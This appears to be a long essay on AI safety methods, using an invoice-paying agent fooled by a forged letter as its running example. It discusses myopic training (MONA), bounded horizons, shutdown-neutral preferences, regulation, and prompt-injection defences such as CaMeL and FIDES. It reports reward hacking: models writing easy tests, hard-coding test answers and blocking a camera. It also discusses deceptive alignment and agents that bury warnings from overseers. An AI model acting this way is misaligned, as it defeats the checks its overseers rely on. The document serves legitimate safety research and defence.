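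and similar paths to all the rewards in between. The agent therefore has a control incentive on every later state and every later reward. In MONA, the only utilities for the choice of a₂ are r₂ᴵ and r₂ᴬ, and both depend on s₂. The agent has a control incentive on s₂ and on those two rewards, but on nothing that comes later.

If a₂ is the act of writing the note, s₃ might be the clerk's decision and r₄₀ the month's score. The note's wording affects the clerk under both kinds of training, but only ordinary training rewards the agent for that effect.

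The diagram has limits that matter for a safety claim. As Everitt and colleagues point out, it shows whether an incentive can exist but not how strong it is, and its accuracy depends on the arrows people draw. It also leaves out side effects. An agent with no incentive to influence the clerk may still happen to write notes that the clerk skims.

### Easy tests and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. One imitates a developer who relies on a model to help check its own work. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, writes ten tests for a small programming problem, then writes a program and earns a score for the share of those tests that the program passes. A fixed copy of the model grades the tests from 0 to 1 on whether each is valid and correct, but not on whether together they cover the problem. The model can hack this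 setup by writing correct but easy tests, then a program that passes them without solving the problem.

The data consisted of 649 training problems and 500 evaluation problems. Gemini was already good at such problems, so it was instructed to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the score for the program also counted towards the writing of the tests.

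Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write easy tests. That model scored higher on its own tests than the MONA model did, but its programs did worse on tests not used in training. The researchers repeated the runs with several random seeds. The MONA models also tried easy tests during training, so a failure to discover the hack does not explain their better result.

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In some runs, the model wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, and the researchers had to penalise long programs to remove the incentive. An agent's explanations could also gradually become misleading wherever the overseer can't check them, because training rewards proposals that look good to the overseer. The case for MONA depends on people being able to detect and prevent tricks within one step more easily than tricks spread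 over forty steps.

A second setting on loan decisions showed the same contrast, with ordinary training producing a two-step hack that MONA avoided.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a game on a 4×4 grid in which the agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent gains 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for any other step, so it can score twice by blocking the camera with a box before pushing both in. The researchers computed the approval from a policy that plays as intended, then added random noise to imitate a fallible overseer. They varied M, the number of steps over which training counts rewards, from 1 (MONA) to 50 (the full game).

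With accurate approval, the agent with a horizon of M = 1 pushed in one box and stopped, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. When the approval was noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to play well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons let it play well without blocking the camera. In a variant where blocking the camera took two or three boxes, agents could have longer horizons without learning to block it. A developer can't simply choose a horizon the same way in a real task, because nobody knows how many steps the shortest hack takes.

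The researchers also trained neural networks on the game. In a first set of three ordinary runs, two learned to block the camera. The researchers then used MONA to train an agent that started with a policy of always blocking it. The agent unlearned the hack in about as many steps as MONA took to teach the task from scratch, with similar results in all three runs. The agent already had the hack and lost it because training no longer rewarded it, so the result can't be explained by MONA only steering the agent away from discovering the hack.

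*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a later independent re-examination of this game, confirmed the contrast using the original team's released result files, without repeating the full training. By the end of ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of games and played as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it blocked the camera in 0.0% of games and played as intended in 99.9%.

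### Where the approval comes from

The theorem holds only if the overseer's approval depends on how an action looks at the time. An overseer who waits to see the results adds an arrow from later states to the approval, which restores the path that MONA was meant to cut.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan setting by having a frozen copy of the model finish the task after each first step and using the copy's final score as the approval. The two-step hack returned because the model being trained could gain by steering the frozen copy, even though it could no longer gain by cooperating with its future self. Similarly, the invoice agent would again learn to bury its warnings if its reviewer graded notes by how quickly a clerk had approved the payments.

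An overseer can evaluate actions in several ways, ranging from pure foresight to pure hindsight. The most cautious overseer asks whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task personally. A less restrictive one predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, and Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases. Using a prediction market to forecast the result is riskier, because traders might spot a hidden trick that will raise the final score and bet on it without telling the overseer, who would then approve the trick without understanding it. An overseer who plays out the whole run and rewards each action for the final result is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

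The length of a step is also a choice. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the longest step that people can evaluate accurately, provided that the agent couldn't do unacceptable harm within it. For the invoice agent, a step might be reading one message, looking up the order and writing the note. If a step covered a whole month, the method would give no protection.

Approval from a perfect player exists only in games, so Heath tried replacing it with a learned overseer. One simple classifier estimated how likely an action was to be part of intended play, another estimated how likely it was to be part of the hack, and the difference was used as the approval. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it played as intended in only 11.9% of games. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at almost everything has little chance to cheat. The run lasted 1,536 training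 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of Heath's configurations had a single random seed. Longer training might have produced either a competent agent or a new hack.

The evidence for MONA comes from small settings. Gemini 1.5 Flash is far weaker than the models of late 2026, and its tasks had two steps, whereas current agents work for hours. Farquhar and colleagues first tried more realistic tasks but found it hard to get even ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. The core team then moved on and invited others to continue the work.

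### How later consequences get back into training

Setting the discount factor to zero may not be enough to make training myopic. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive present if some behaviour would raise performance, and hidden if the learning method keeps the learner from responding to it. Changing the method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the reward stays the same.

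Their test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by half a point but lowers the next round's by a full point, so a myopic learner should defect every time and a far-sighted one should cooperate. Simple policy-gradient learners with a discount factor of zero did defect.

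The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. A learner that happens to cooperate benefits from its own earlier cooperation, so it scores well and gets copied. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating, even though each one's own training still gave no weight to future rewards.

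Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from the rewards seen after taking it, could fail even without such an outer loop. With a discount factor of zero, it still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner usually repeats its last move, so most of its rewards are 0 for cooperating after it cooperated, or −½ for defecting after it defected. This correlation can make cooperation look as good as defection.

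Krueger and colleagues found that context swapping was a partial remedy. It moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner receives the later benefits of its actions. This reduced cooperation to nearly normal levels in most of the simple tests, but did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

These results affect how the invoice developer should word its claim. Suppose it trains twenty versions of the agent myopically, runs each through a simulated year and sells the one with the best results. Training never rewarded a step for what happened after it, but the developer has still selected for whatever raised the yearly result, possibly including notes that clerks skim. The claim must therefore cover selection too: "No reward, and no choice between versions of the agent, depended on what happened after the step in question." To check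 this, an auditor also needs records of which versions the developer kept. Few developers could make the claim in full, because they want to know which version works best before they sell it. A weaker claim would state how many versions they compared and on what results.

Even if the full claim holds, the forged letter can still work. If a reviewer approves a payment to a new account because the letter looks genuine, myopic training will teach the agent to make such payments, so the firm still needs its register check. But the agent has one less reason to hide the letter's warning signs from the clerk.

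### Long-term aims after short-sighted training

Farquhar and colleagues claim that MONA gives an agent no incentive to learn multi-step reward hacks. The trained agent could still have long-term aims, because rewards shape its weights and the resulting aims may differ from what was rewarded.

There is some reason to expect that training on an overseer's approval will produce long-term aims. The overseer approves actions partly because of their likely consequences, so a capable model will form its own expectations about the future to predict approval, and these will tend to agree with the overseer's. Training might then produce a model that cares about some future result, because in training this leads to much the same actions as caring about approval. If the model gave up approval now for a later gain, training would correct it. But as long as both aims lead to the same actions, each reward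 strengthens the long-term one. They may lead to different actions only when the model meets an opportunity unlike anything in training, and a correction could then come too late.

A system can learn an aim that fits its training but leads to different behavior in new conditions, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Karnofsky's version of process-based supervision may add to the danger by allowing hours of unseen thinking within a step. To do well, the model has to become good at planning and finding unusual strategies, and it could use the same skills for aims that extend beyond the step.

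Earlier interest in myopia came from a similar worry about deceptively aligned models, which behave well in training while holding other aims. According to Heath, work by Hubinger and colleagues on such models led to support for myopic training as a partial countermeasure. A model that cared only about the present step would have no reason to behave well now in order to act differently later. But that argument requires the model itself to be myopic, which myopic training doesn't guarantee.

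Farquhar and colleagues accept this. An agent might, they write, reason about its own situation and choose an action that commits its future selves to some goal, even though training never rewarded it for doing so, but they don't think this has to happen. They also expect MONA to help indirectly, because it may keep models from learning to encode their reasoning, and a scheming model that hasn't learned to do so would be easier to control. And they consider reward hacking a serious problem in its own right, for instance if people want AI to do safety research and can't specify a good reward for it.

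The two sides agree that myopic training removes one source of dangerous behaviour, but disagree about how much of the danger comes from that source. Karnofsky hoped that removing it would be substantial progress and perhaps even enough. The theorem and the experiments do not support the claim that it would be enough, because they concern what training rewards, and none of the experiments looked for aims that training did not reward.

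### The cost in ability

Myopic training could also make agents less useful. Suppose an AI system is designing an aircraft and proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be the right question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project can't tell. Because training doesn't reward the system for the project's success, the auditor must rank this question above thousands of others that look just as reasonable, and might have to repeat much of the work to do so. The problem is worst for actions meant to gather information, since their value depends on what the system doesn't know yet.

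A myopically trained system also can't learn to act well for reasons that its overseer doesn't understand. The standard example is move 37 in a 2016 match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, a move that experts found baffling at first and later admired. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would make such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, and that a MONA agent will almost by definition collect less of the measured reward than an ordinary one.

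Farquhar and colleagues reply that the loss is often smaller than it looks. People can judge many plans that they could not have produced, and an agent can explain its reasons or work at a speed and scale that no person could match. The overseer's judgements also don't all have to be perfect. If an overseer wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table, the overseer can approve going back at the next step. For computer tasks, the overseer could also see the immediate effect of each action, which prevents many simple mistakes and seems safe. In early 2025 they nevertheless thought that MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They intended MONA for systems whose tricks people can no longer detect.

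The aircraft and restaurant examples are both plausible, and which one a task resembles depends on how much an overseer must know to judge a single step. Handling invoices is close to the restaurant example. An accountant doesn't need to read the rest of the month's mail to tell whether a note clearly describes a change of account, and the firm has no use for a payment that is correct for reasons its accountants can't understand. Under myopic training, the firm loses some punctuality because its agent no longer learns which wording gets a busy clerk to approve a payment quickly.

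## Bounded horizon as a limit on tasks, memory and preferences

The designer's second claim was that each call does one short task and keeps no memory. That is false of the trained agent, which handles a month of mail in a single run. The firm could have the scaffold split the month's mail into short runs, but a run can be short in some respects and not others.

### Four ways for a horizon to be short

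A bounded horizon is a stated limit on how long a task runs, how long memory lasts or how far ahead a system's preferences reach. Training has a horizon too, the period over which it scores success. An agent can stay within any one of these limits and exceed another:

| What has a limit | An invoice agent within the limit | What the limit leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | It works for ten minutes each morning | It reads the notes it left yesterday and continues the same plan |
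| State kept after a task | Software erases everything the agent saved at the end of the month | A month is long enough for a plan of many steps |
| Scoring period | Training scores each payment the same day | In use, the agent runs for a year and keeps all its notes |
| Reach of preferences | It cares only about the invoice in front of it | Its files pile up, and later runs read them |

Running time and storage are the easiest to check, because the scaffold has a clock and an engineer can list the files. The scoring period is in the developer's training records. No log records how far into the future an agent's preferences extend, because a preference concerns what the agent would choose in many situations, including ones it has never faced.

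An agent can pass the three easier checks, on task length, memory and training score, and still have long-term aims. Suppose it runs for ten minutes, saves nothing and is scored in training only on those ten minutes, but prefers that a certain supplier still be in business next year. Myopic training doesn't rule out this preference, and the agent could act on it within the ten minutes by persuading a clerk to place a standing order with the supplier.

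### Drexler's bounded services

Comprehensive AI Services is a picture of advanced AI in which systems do bounded tasks. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) offered it as an alternative to the usual picture of a single agent that improves itself and pursues its goals across the whole world. People would instead get general ability from a large collection of services, such as translation, theorem proving and aircraft design, and one of the services would develop new ones. Each service is meant to "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times".

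The safety argument combines two ideas from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help with many goals. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system with almost any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. If so, a very intelligent system can have the goal of translating one sentence, and acquiring a data centre would waste its effort. Drexler expected training for efficiency to remove such unnecessary steps.

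A narrow goal is not enough by itself. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery could serve the goal of playing the best possible game of chess. The limits on time and resources make that plan useless. Drexler also describes a system without these limits, a reinforcement learner with internet access whose objective is to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet that a share price will fall and then crash a power grid to make sure it does.

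Drexler expected advanced systems to consist of parts with distinct skills, and he saw no compelling advantage in training one undifferentiated system on radically different tasks. Developers have since found such an advantage, and a single language model now writes code, searches the web and handles payments. The argument about bounded tasks still holds, because a developer can give one large network only a sentence to translate and a time limit. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler's later restatement for language models, still presents general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

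Competition is a bigger problem for the proposal. A customer who has to restart an agent every ten minutes will prefer a supplier whose agent can process a month's mail unattended. Drexler accepted that in markets and on battlefields, the advantages of speed and decision quality can lead people to hand tactical control to AI despite the risks. But he thought they had little reason to hand over strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people can evaluate advice before acting on it. That argument is reasonable for a decision like a company merger, but it doesn't cover invoice processing, where each decision is small and the firm saves money because nobody has to review it.

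### An agent in a sealed room

Researchers have proved something about short horizons in one idealised case, by combining a limit on the scoring period with a locked door. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe BoMAI, a reinforcement learner on a computer in a sealed room. An operator in the room reads the text it prints, types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. The work comes in episodes of m steps. At step j of episode i, the agent acts to maximise

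E[r(i, j) + r(i, j+1) + … + r(i, m−1)]

where r(i, j) is the reward at that step. Rewards in later episodes don't count. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step earns 0.

No information can leave the room while the door is shut. The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then the episode's rewards are final. Power over the outside world therefore can't increase the reward the agent is maximising. In a causal influence diagram, no path of arrows runs from an action through the outside world to a reward in the same episode.

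The design needs both the room and an objective limited to the current episode. An agent with the same objective and an internet connection might seize control of its rewards before the episode ended. An agent in the same room whose objective also covered later episodes might persuade the operator to do something outside that would increase its reward next week. BoMAI does, however, keep its whole history from earlier episodes and learn from it, so it does not satisfy the "no memory" half of the invoice designer's claim.

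Cohen and colleagues found a gap in the argument from the diagram. The agent has to learn how its rewards arise, and two explanations may fit its experience. The reward could be the number the operator types, or it could be the number held in a certain memory cell, which somebody could change after the operator leaves. The two explanations make the same predictions as long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory. But an agent that relied on the memory-cell explanation might trick the operator into starting a process that later alters the cell.

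The paper's solution is to make the agent favour explanations that need little memory during an episode. Before seeing any evidence, the agent gives an explanation that needs ℓ cells of memory a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1, so a small β heavily penalises every extra cell. An explanation in which outside events affect the current rewards needs memory to track those events during the episode, whereas one that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens can postpone predicting that world until then.

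Cohen and colleagues call an explanation benign if the rewards in it do not depend on outside events that the episode's own actions caused. The result rests on what they call the Space Requirements Assumption: any sufficiently accurate explanation that isn't benign needs more memory during the episode than the true explanation does. The proof then takes three steps:

1. After enough episodes, the explanation the agent uses is as accurate as the assumption requires.
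2. If β is small enough, the agent will very probably settle on explanations that need no more memory than the true one.
3. By the assumption, an accurate explanation that needs no more memory than the true one is benign.

The probability that the agent eventually plans only with benign explanations therefore approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

The evidence for the assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues found that programs scoring above the median on a public reinforcement-learning leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. That fits the general idea that modelling more of the world takes more memory, but the assumption covers every accurate explanation that isn't benign. The theorem also gives no date by which the agent becomes safe. The algorithm's designers call it "wildly intractable".

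An invoice agent can't work in such a room, because it sends money during its run. The firm could imitate the design by having the agent prepare a list of payments offline, which a reviewer would score before anyone pays. Training would then not reward the agent for what its payments led to. But the forged letter would still be in the mail, and the fraudster's account could still end up on the list.

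### Preferences between histories of equal length

The sealed room limits the agent's horizon from outside. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed changing the agent's preferences instead, so that it has no reason to lengthen or shorten its own run. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives the condition, called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. An agent that meets it prefers one run to another only if both have the same length. It might prefer a 20-day run with 81 correct payments to a 20-day run with 80, but would have no preference between either of them and a 10-day run with 40.

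Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If the agent were indifferent between the 10-day run and each of the 20-day runs, to be consistent it would also have to be indifferent between 80 and 81 payments, and it would have no reason to do its job properly. POST avoids this by leaving some pairs of outcomes unranked.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested the idea in gridworlds, simple games on a grid. The agent could make the game last longer by moving onto a button. The training reward, called DReST, is lower for lengths that the agent has already produced in a series of games. An agent that can't tell what it did in earlier games does best by choosing among the lengths at random and performing as well as it can within each. The researchers measured neutrality, which is highest when every available length is equally likely, and usefulness, which is performance relative to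 the length of the game. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

However, a perfectly neutral agent doesn't always leave the button alone. If there are two possible lengths, it chooses the longer one half the time. The proposal depends on the agent being unwilling to give up anything of value to change the length, and POST doesn't establish this by itself. POST only covers preferences between finished histories, whereas a real agent chooses between gambles. Suppose that misleading a clerk would cut the chance of an early stop from 50% to 10%. We need a further principle for gambles between lengths to predict whether the agent would do it.

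POST also doesn't limit how far ahead an agent plans. An agent that satisfies POST can strongly prefer one ten-year history to another and work towards it throughout. Outside a gridworld, it may be unclear when a history ends. If the invoice agent's run stops on Friday but a second agent carries on from its instructions on Monday, the developer has to decide whether that is one history or two.

### A legal category for long-term planning

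A rule for developers could also refer to horizons without mentioning how a system is built. Michael Cohen, one of BoMAI's designers, later proposed such a rule with several colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) recommends barring developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them. A long-term planning agent is, roughly, an algorithm designed to prefer the plans it expects to serve a goal best over a long period. This definition applies whether the agent consists of one network or many, so a developer can't avoid the rule by rearranging the parts.

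The case for a ban is that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this in a sufficiently capable agent. An inspector therefore can't establish that an agent is safe by watching it behave well, but can check the training records for the objective and scoring period. The same evidence would support a claim about myopic training.

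Deciding where to draw the line is harder. The invoice agent's training rewarded results over a month, and a legislator would have to decide whether a month is long and whether an agent that pays bills is capable enough to matter. A developer might also train a model only on one-hour tasks, then sell it in a scaffold that restarts it every hour with its saved notes. The training would look short-term, but the product could pursue a plan for a year. *Position* (2025) proposes basing regulation on the sequences of actions that agents take autonomously. Such a rule would apply more directly to the restarted agent because it would be based on what the product does in use.

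### What may survive the task

For the firm, the limit on memory is the most useful part of the second claim. Suppose the agent reads the forged letter on Monday and writes in its notes that Harrow Paper has a new account. On Friday it reads the notes, which contain the account number but not the suspicious letter. In the assembled version, the reader's next call would have started with no information from Monday.

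The firm can restate this half of the claim as "No state survives the task except through these listed records." The system here is the model, the scaffold and all the storage they can write to, and a task lasts from the clerk's instruction to the last payment. The list might contain the supplier register, which only clerks can edit, and a log of payments. In terms of probabilities, the claim is

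Pr(next run | listed records, new mail, earlier runs) = Pr(next run | listed records, new mail)

If the claim holds, someone who knows the listed records and the new mail can't predict the agent's payments any better by also learning what happened in earlier runs. Since the claim compares different possible pasts, a single log can't refute it. An auditor could give the same records and mail many times to a fresh copy of the agent and to a copy that has worked for a month, then compare their payments. A clear difference would mean that something unlisted had survived from earlier runs, but finding none wouldn't prove the claim for mail the auditor never tried.

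If the file where the agent saves notes isn't on the list, the claim is false as soon as the agent uses that file. If the firm adds the file, the claim becomes true but rules out very little, because the agent can write anything in free text. The list therefore has to be short, and each record on it needs a fixed format and a rule about who may change it. A notes file that allowed only an invoice number and one of the words "paid", "held" or "queried" would be far less useful to a fraudster.

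Shared files are easier to overlook. The agent may save a spreadsheet in a folder that the next run happens to open, or leave a remark in a calendar entry. The agents that repeated the Fermat proof could pass work on through their shared repository and database. The firm has to compare every place one run can write to with every place a later run can read, and list or block each match. The mailbox is one match, since an agent that emails itself a reminder has created a record, even though the reminder arrives as "new mail" and so satisfies the equation. Blocking the agent's mail to itself isn't quite enough, because a supplier's reply may quote what the agent wrote.

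Further training on past runs can also preserve memory. The firm may erase every file each night but still send its logs to the developer, who uses them to train the next version. If a payment to the fraudster counted as correct and on time because nobody had noticed the fraud, training makes similar payments more likely. The memory is then in the weights, where nobody can read it as a record.

Drexler recommended this kind of pooled learning. He noted that a fleet of self-driving cars can send its experience to a central developer, who trains an upgrade and tests it before release. A fleet of N vehicles gathers a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one vehicle would need. If developers promptly correct the cause of each new error, the chance that any particular vehicle encounters that error first is also at most 1/N. A firm that forbids all learning from past runs avoids the risk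 but also loses these benefits.

But as Drexler also observed, each released version can stay fixed while in use, which allows a weaker claim: "Between releases, no state survives the task except through these listed records, and the developer discloses which past runs it used to train each release." The firm can check the first half by inspecting its own storage, but it needs the developer's records to check the second. It should also repeat its tests after every release.

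This claim doesn't refer to any particular module, it could turn out to be false, and an auditor can partly check it. If it holds, a forged account number can't reach later runs through the agent's own notes. The run that reads the letter could still pay the fraudster, so the register check is necessary.

### How much fits into one run

A bounded horizon gives less protection when a single run does more. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how much a model can do with the time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, and found a horizon of about 50 minutes for the leading models of early 2025. The horizon had doubled about every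 seven months since 2019.

At that pace, three more doublings would have brought the horizon to almost seven hours by November 2026, close to a full working day in a single run. Kwa and colleagues thought the trend might already have accelerated in 2024, in which case the horizon would now be longer. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that such capabilities are getting harder to measure.

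These figures don't transfer directly to invoices. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that the human times are those of a capable newcomer, who would be slower than someone already familiar with the project. Other kinds of work show similar exponential trends, but with different horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 50-minute horizon could then be anywhere from about 22 minutes to just under two hours.

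When the designer of the assembled agent promised "one short task", the reader could do little more in one call than summarise a message. A current agent could rewrite the firm's payment software in a single run. A limit on elapsed time is also weak because agents can work in parallel. The Fermat repeat lasted little more than a day, but its thousand agents could together do up to 28,700 hours of work.

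The firm would do better to limit the effects directly. The scaffold could block any payment that takes the total for a run above $20,000, however few steps the agent has taken. If the agent can start another run, the limit has to apply to the total for the week instead, and the scaffold needs the payment totals from earlier runs. These are in the payment log, which is already on the list of records allowed to survive.

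## Information flow as a limit on what may influence what

A weekly cap limits how much a fraudster can take, but it doesn't stop him from writing something that an agent reads and acts on. The designer's third claim, that the module that reads outside mail cannot trigger a payment, was supposed to prevent this. The assembled agent followed that rule, but the forged Harrow Paper letter still led to the fraudster being paid, because the other modules passed his account number along. For the trained agent, the claim is false because the same model reads the mail and sends the money.

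The firm wants to prevent outsiders' text from determining where its money goes. Information-flow control is a way to state and enforce such limits on influence. Software labels data by secrecy or trustworthiness, keeps the labels attached as programs copy and combine the data, and uses them to block prohibited actions.

### Labels and the rule for combining them

An integrity label marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). A confidentiality label marks it as public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high). According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), these are the most common kinds of label. Anything computed from several pieces of data takes the most restrictive label among them. With the symbol ⊔ for combining,

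T ⊔ U = U and L ⊔ H = H

A summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is therefore untrusted, and a total that includes one secret price is secret.

A confidentiality label can also list the people who may read something, and combining two such labels keeps only the names on both lists. Suppose the clerks and Harrow Paper may see Harrow's prices, while the clerks and a rival may see the rival's. Then only the clerks may see a note that compares the prices. Combining two lists of possible authors instead keeps every name, because anyone who could have written either piece could have influenced the result.

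The labels have no effect until a rule uses them. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give two rules that software can check before an agent calls a tool. A consequential action, such as a payment, goes ahead only if the choice of action and all the action's arguments are trusted. A call that sends data out goes ahead only if every recipient may read that data. The second rule alone would not stop the forged letter from redirecting a payment, but it would stop the agent from sending out the rival's price list when a letter asks for it.

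### One forged letter in two agents

Suppose the scaffold labels data as it enters. It marks the firm's instruction, orders and supplier register as trusted, and every message from outside as untrusted. The payment tool accepts only a trusted account number.

In the assembled agent, the reader's report inherits the letter's untrusted label. The planner reads the report, so the list of payments becomes untrusted too. When the payer tries to send $1,840 to the new account, the scaffold checks the label on the account number and blocks the call before it reaches the bank.

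The scaffold would also refuse a genuine invoice, because that account number also came from a message. The strict rule would block a number taken from the register too. The agent looked up Harrow Paper because a message mentioned it, so the result depends on untrusted data and inherits its label.

The firm therefore needs an exception, which researchers call endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat some untrusted data as trusted. It can do this at the register check by endorsing any account that the register returns, whatever message prompted the lookup. If the register has 200 suppliers, whoever writes a message can then influence the account by at most log₂ 200 bits, or about 7.6, and none of the 200 choices is the fraudster's account.

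The trained agent has a single context, meaning all the text its model has received so far in the run. When the agent opens its first message, the whole context becomes untrusted, and so does every later call. Without an exception, the agent can't pay anybody for the rest of the month. The same remedy works here if the firm changes the payment tool so that the agent names only a supplier and an order, and the scaffold takes the account from the register and the amount from the order.

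### Noninterference, with and without chance

Labels are bookkeeping, and a label can be wrong. Noninterference is what correct bookkeeping should deliver: changing one class of inputs makes no difference to one class of outputs. Take a program that always gives the same output for the same input. Let t be its trusted input, u its untrusted input and f(t, u) the part of its output labelled trusted. Integrity requires

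f(t, u) = f(t, u′) for every t, u and u′

For secrecy, the firm would vary the secret inputs and compare the public outputs. Either way, the definition requires comparing runs, so it is a hyperproperty.

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the definition has to compare probabilities:

Pr(trusted output | t, u) = Pr(trusted output | t, u′)

This catches the program that outputs a secret bit 99 times in 100, which passed the cruder test on possible outputs.

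Some runs also never finish, or a policy check stops them, and whether that happens may depend on the mail. Most security guarantees allow this leak. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines a guarantee of this kind for language-model agents. Each input yields a list of probabilities for the possible finished outcomes, and the list may add up to less than 1 because some runs don't finish. Two lists μ and ν are compatible if some third list ω is at least as large as both at every outcome and adds up to no more than 1. The agent satisfies termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference if inputs that differ only in the hidden class always give compatible lists.

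Suppose the agent pays Harrow's registered account with probability 0.9 after a genuine letter and 0.7 after a forged one, and otherwise stops. The lists are compatible because ω can give that account 0.9. If the agent instead paid the fraudster with probability 0.7 after a forged letter, the lists would be incompatible, because ω would need to give 0.9 to Harrow's account and 0.7 to the fraudster's, which add up to more than 1.

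Compatibility also limits the leak. The distance between the two lists, defined as half the sum of |μ − ν|, is at most the average probability of not finishing. In the harmless case, the distance is 0.1 and the limit is 0.2. If every run finishes, the limit is zero, so the lists must be identical.

### CaMeL: keeping control apart from data

Prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows instructions hidden in data it was only meant to read. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed a defence much like the designer's third claim. In his dual-LLM pattern, a privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

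Debenedetti and colleagues built on this pattern in 2025 with CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python before any outside data is read. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs a value from an untrusted document, the quarantined model extracts it, and the interpreter stores the value with a record of where it came from and who may read it.

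The forged letter can't add a step to such a program. It can only change a value, such as the account number, and the record attached to that value lets the payment tool's policy block it. Willison's pattern protects the choice of actions, and CaMeL also protects the data those actions use. The designer's assembled agent doesn't fully have either protection, because a letter can influence its planner through the reader's free-text reports.

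Accounts differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark with comparable task performance, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging software, and pairs them with injected instructions. Later reruns found a larger loss. In the *SecureClaw* (2026) comparison, none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL on the banking tasks alone. With either of two models, it completed 18 of 48 runs with its policies on, compared with 32 or 34 with them off. The two separate reruns both found that CaMeL completed about a third of the tasks, though both teams were comparing it with systems of their own,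 and someone who knew it better might get better results.

### FIDES: labels on the planner's context

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which keeps the usual agent loop, in which a model calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. FIDES keeps a label on the model's context and updates it whenever the model reads something. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against the policy.

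FIDES keeps the context trusted for longer by storing an untrusted result under a name such as "message 14, body" and showing the planner only the name. The planner can pass the name to another tool without seeing the text. It can also query a quarantined model about the text and restrict the answer, for instance to yes or no. A policy may then allow a consequential action to use the answer, on the grounds that an attacker can convey little in one bit.

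The AgentDojo experiments with GPT-4o separate the effect of the label check from the effect of hiding text. The attack counts cover all four environments and exclude cases that the researchers judged harmless on inspection. The completion rates are for banking tasks without an attack.

| Planner | Successful attacks, no check | Successful attacks, with check | Banking tasks, no check | Banking tasks, with check |
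|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model that reads everything | 152 | 0 | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| Untrusted text always hidden | 0 | 0 | 57.4% | 56.3% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 65.0% | 52.5% |

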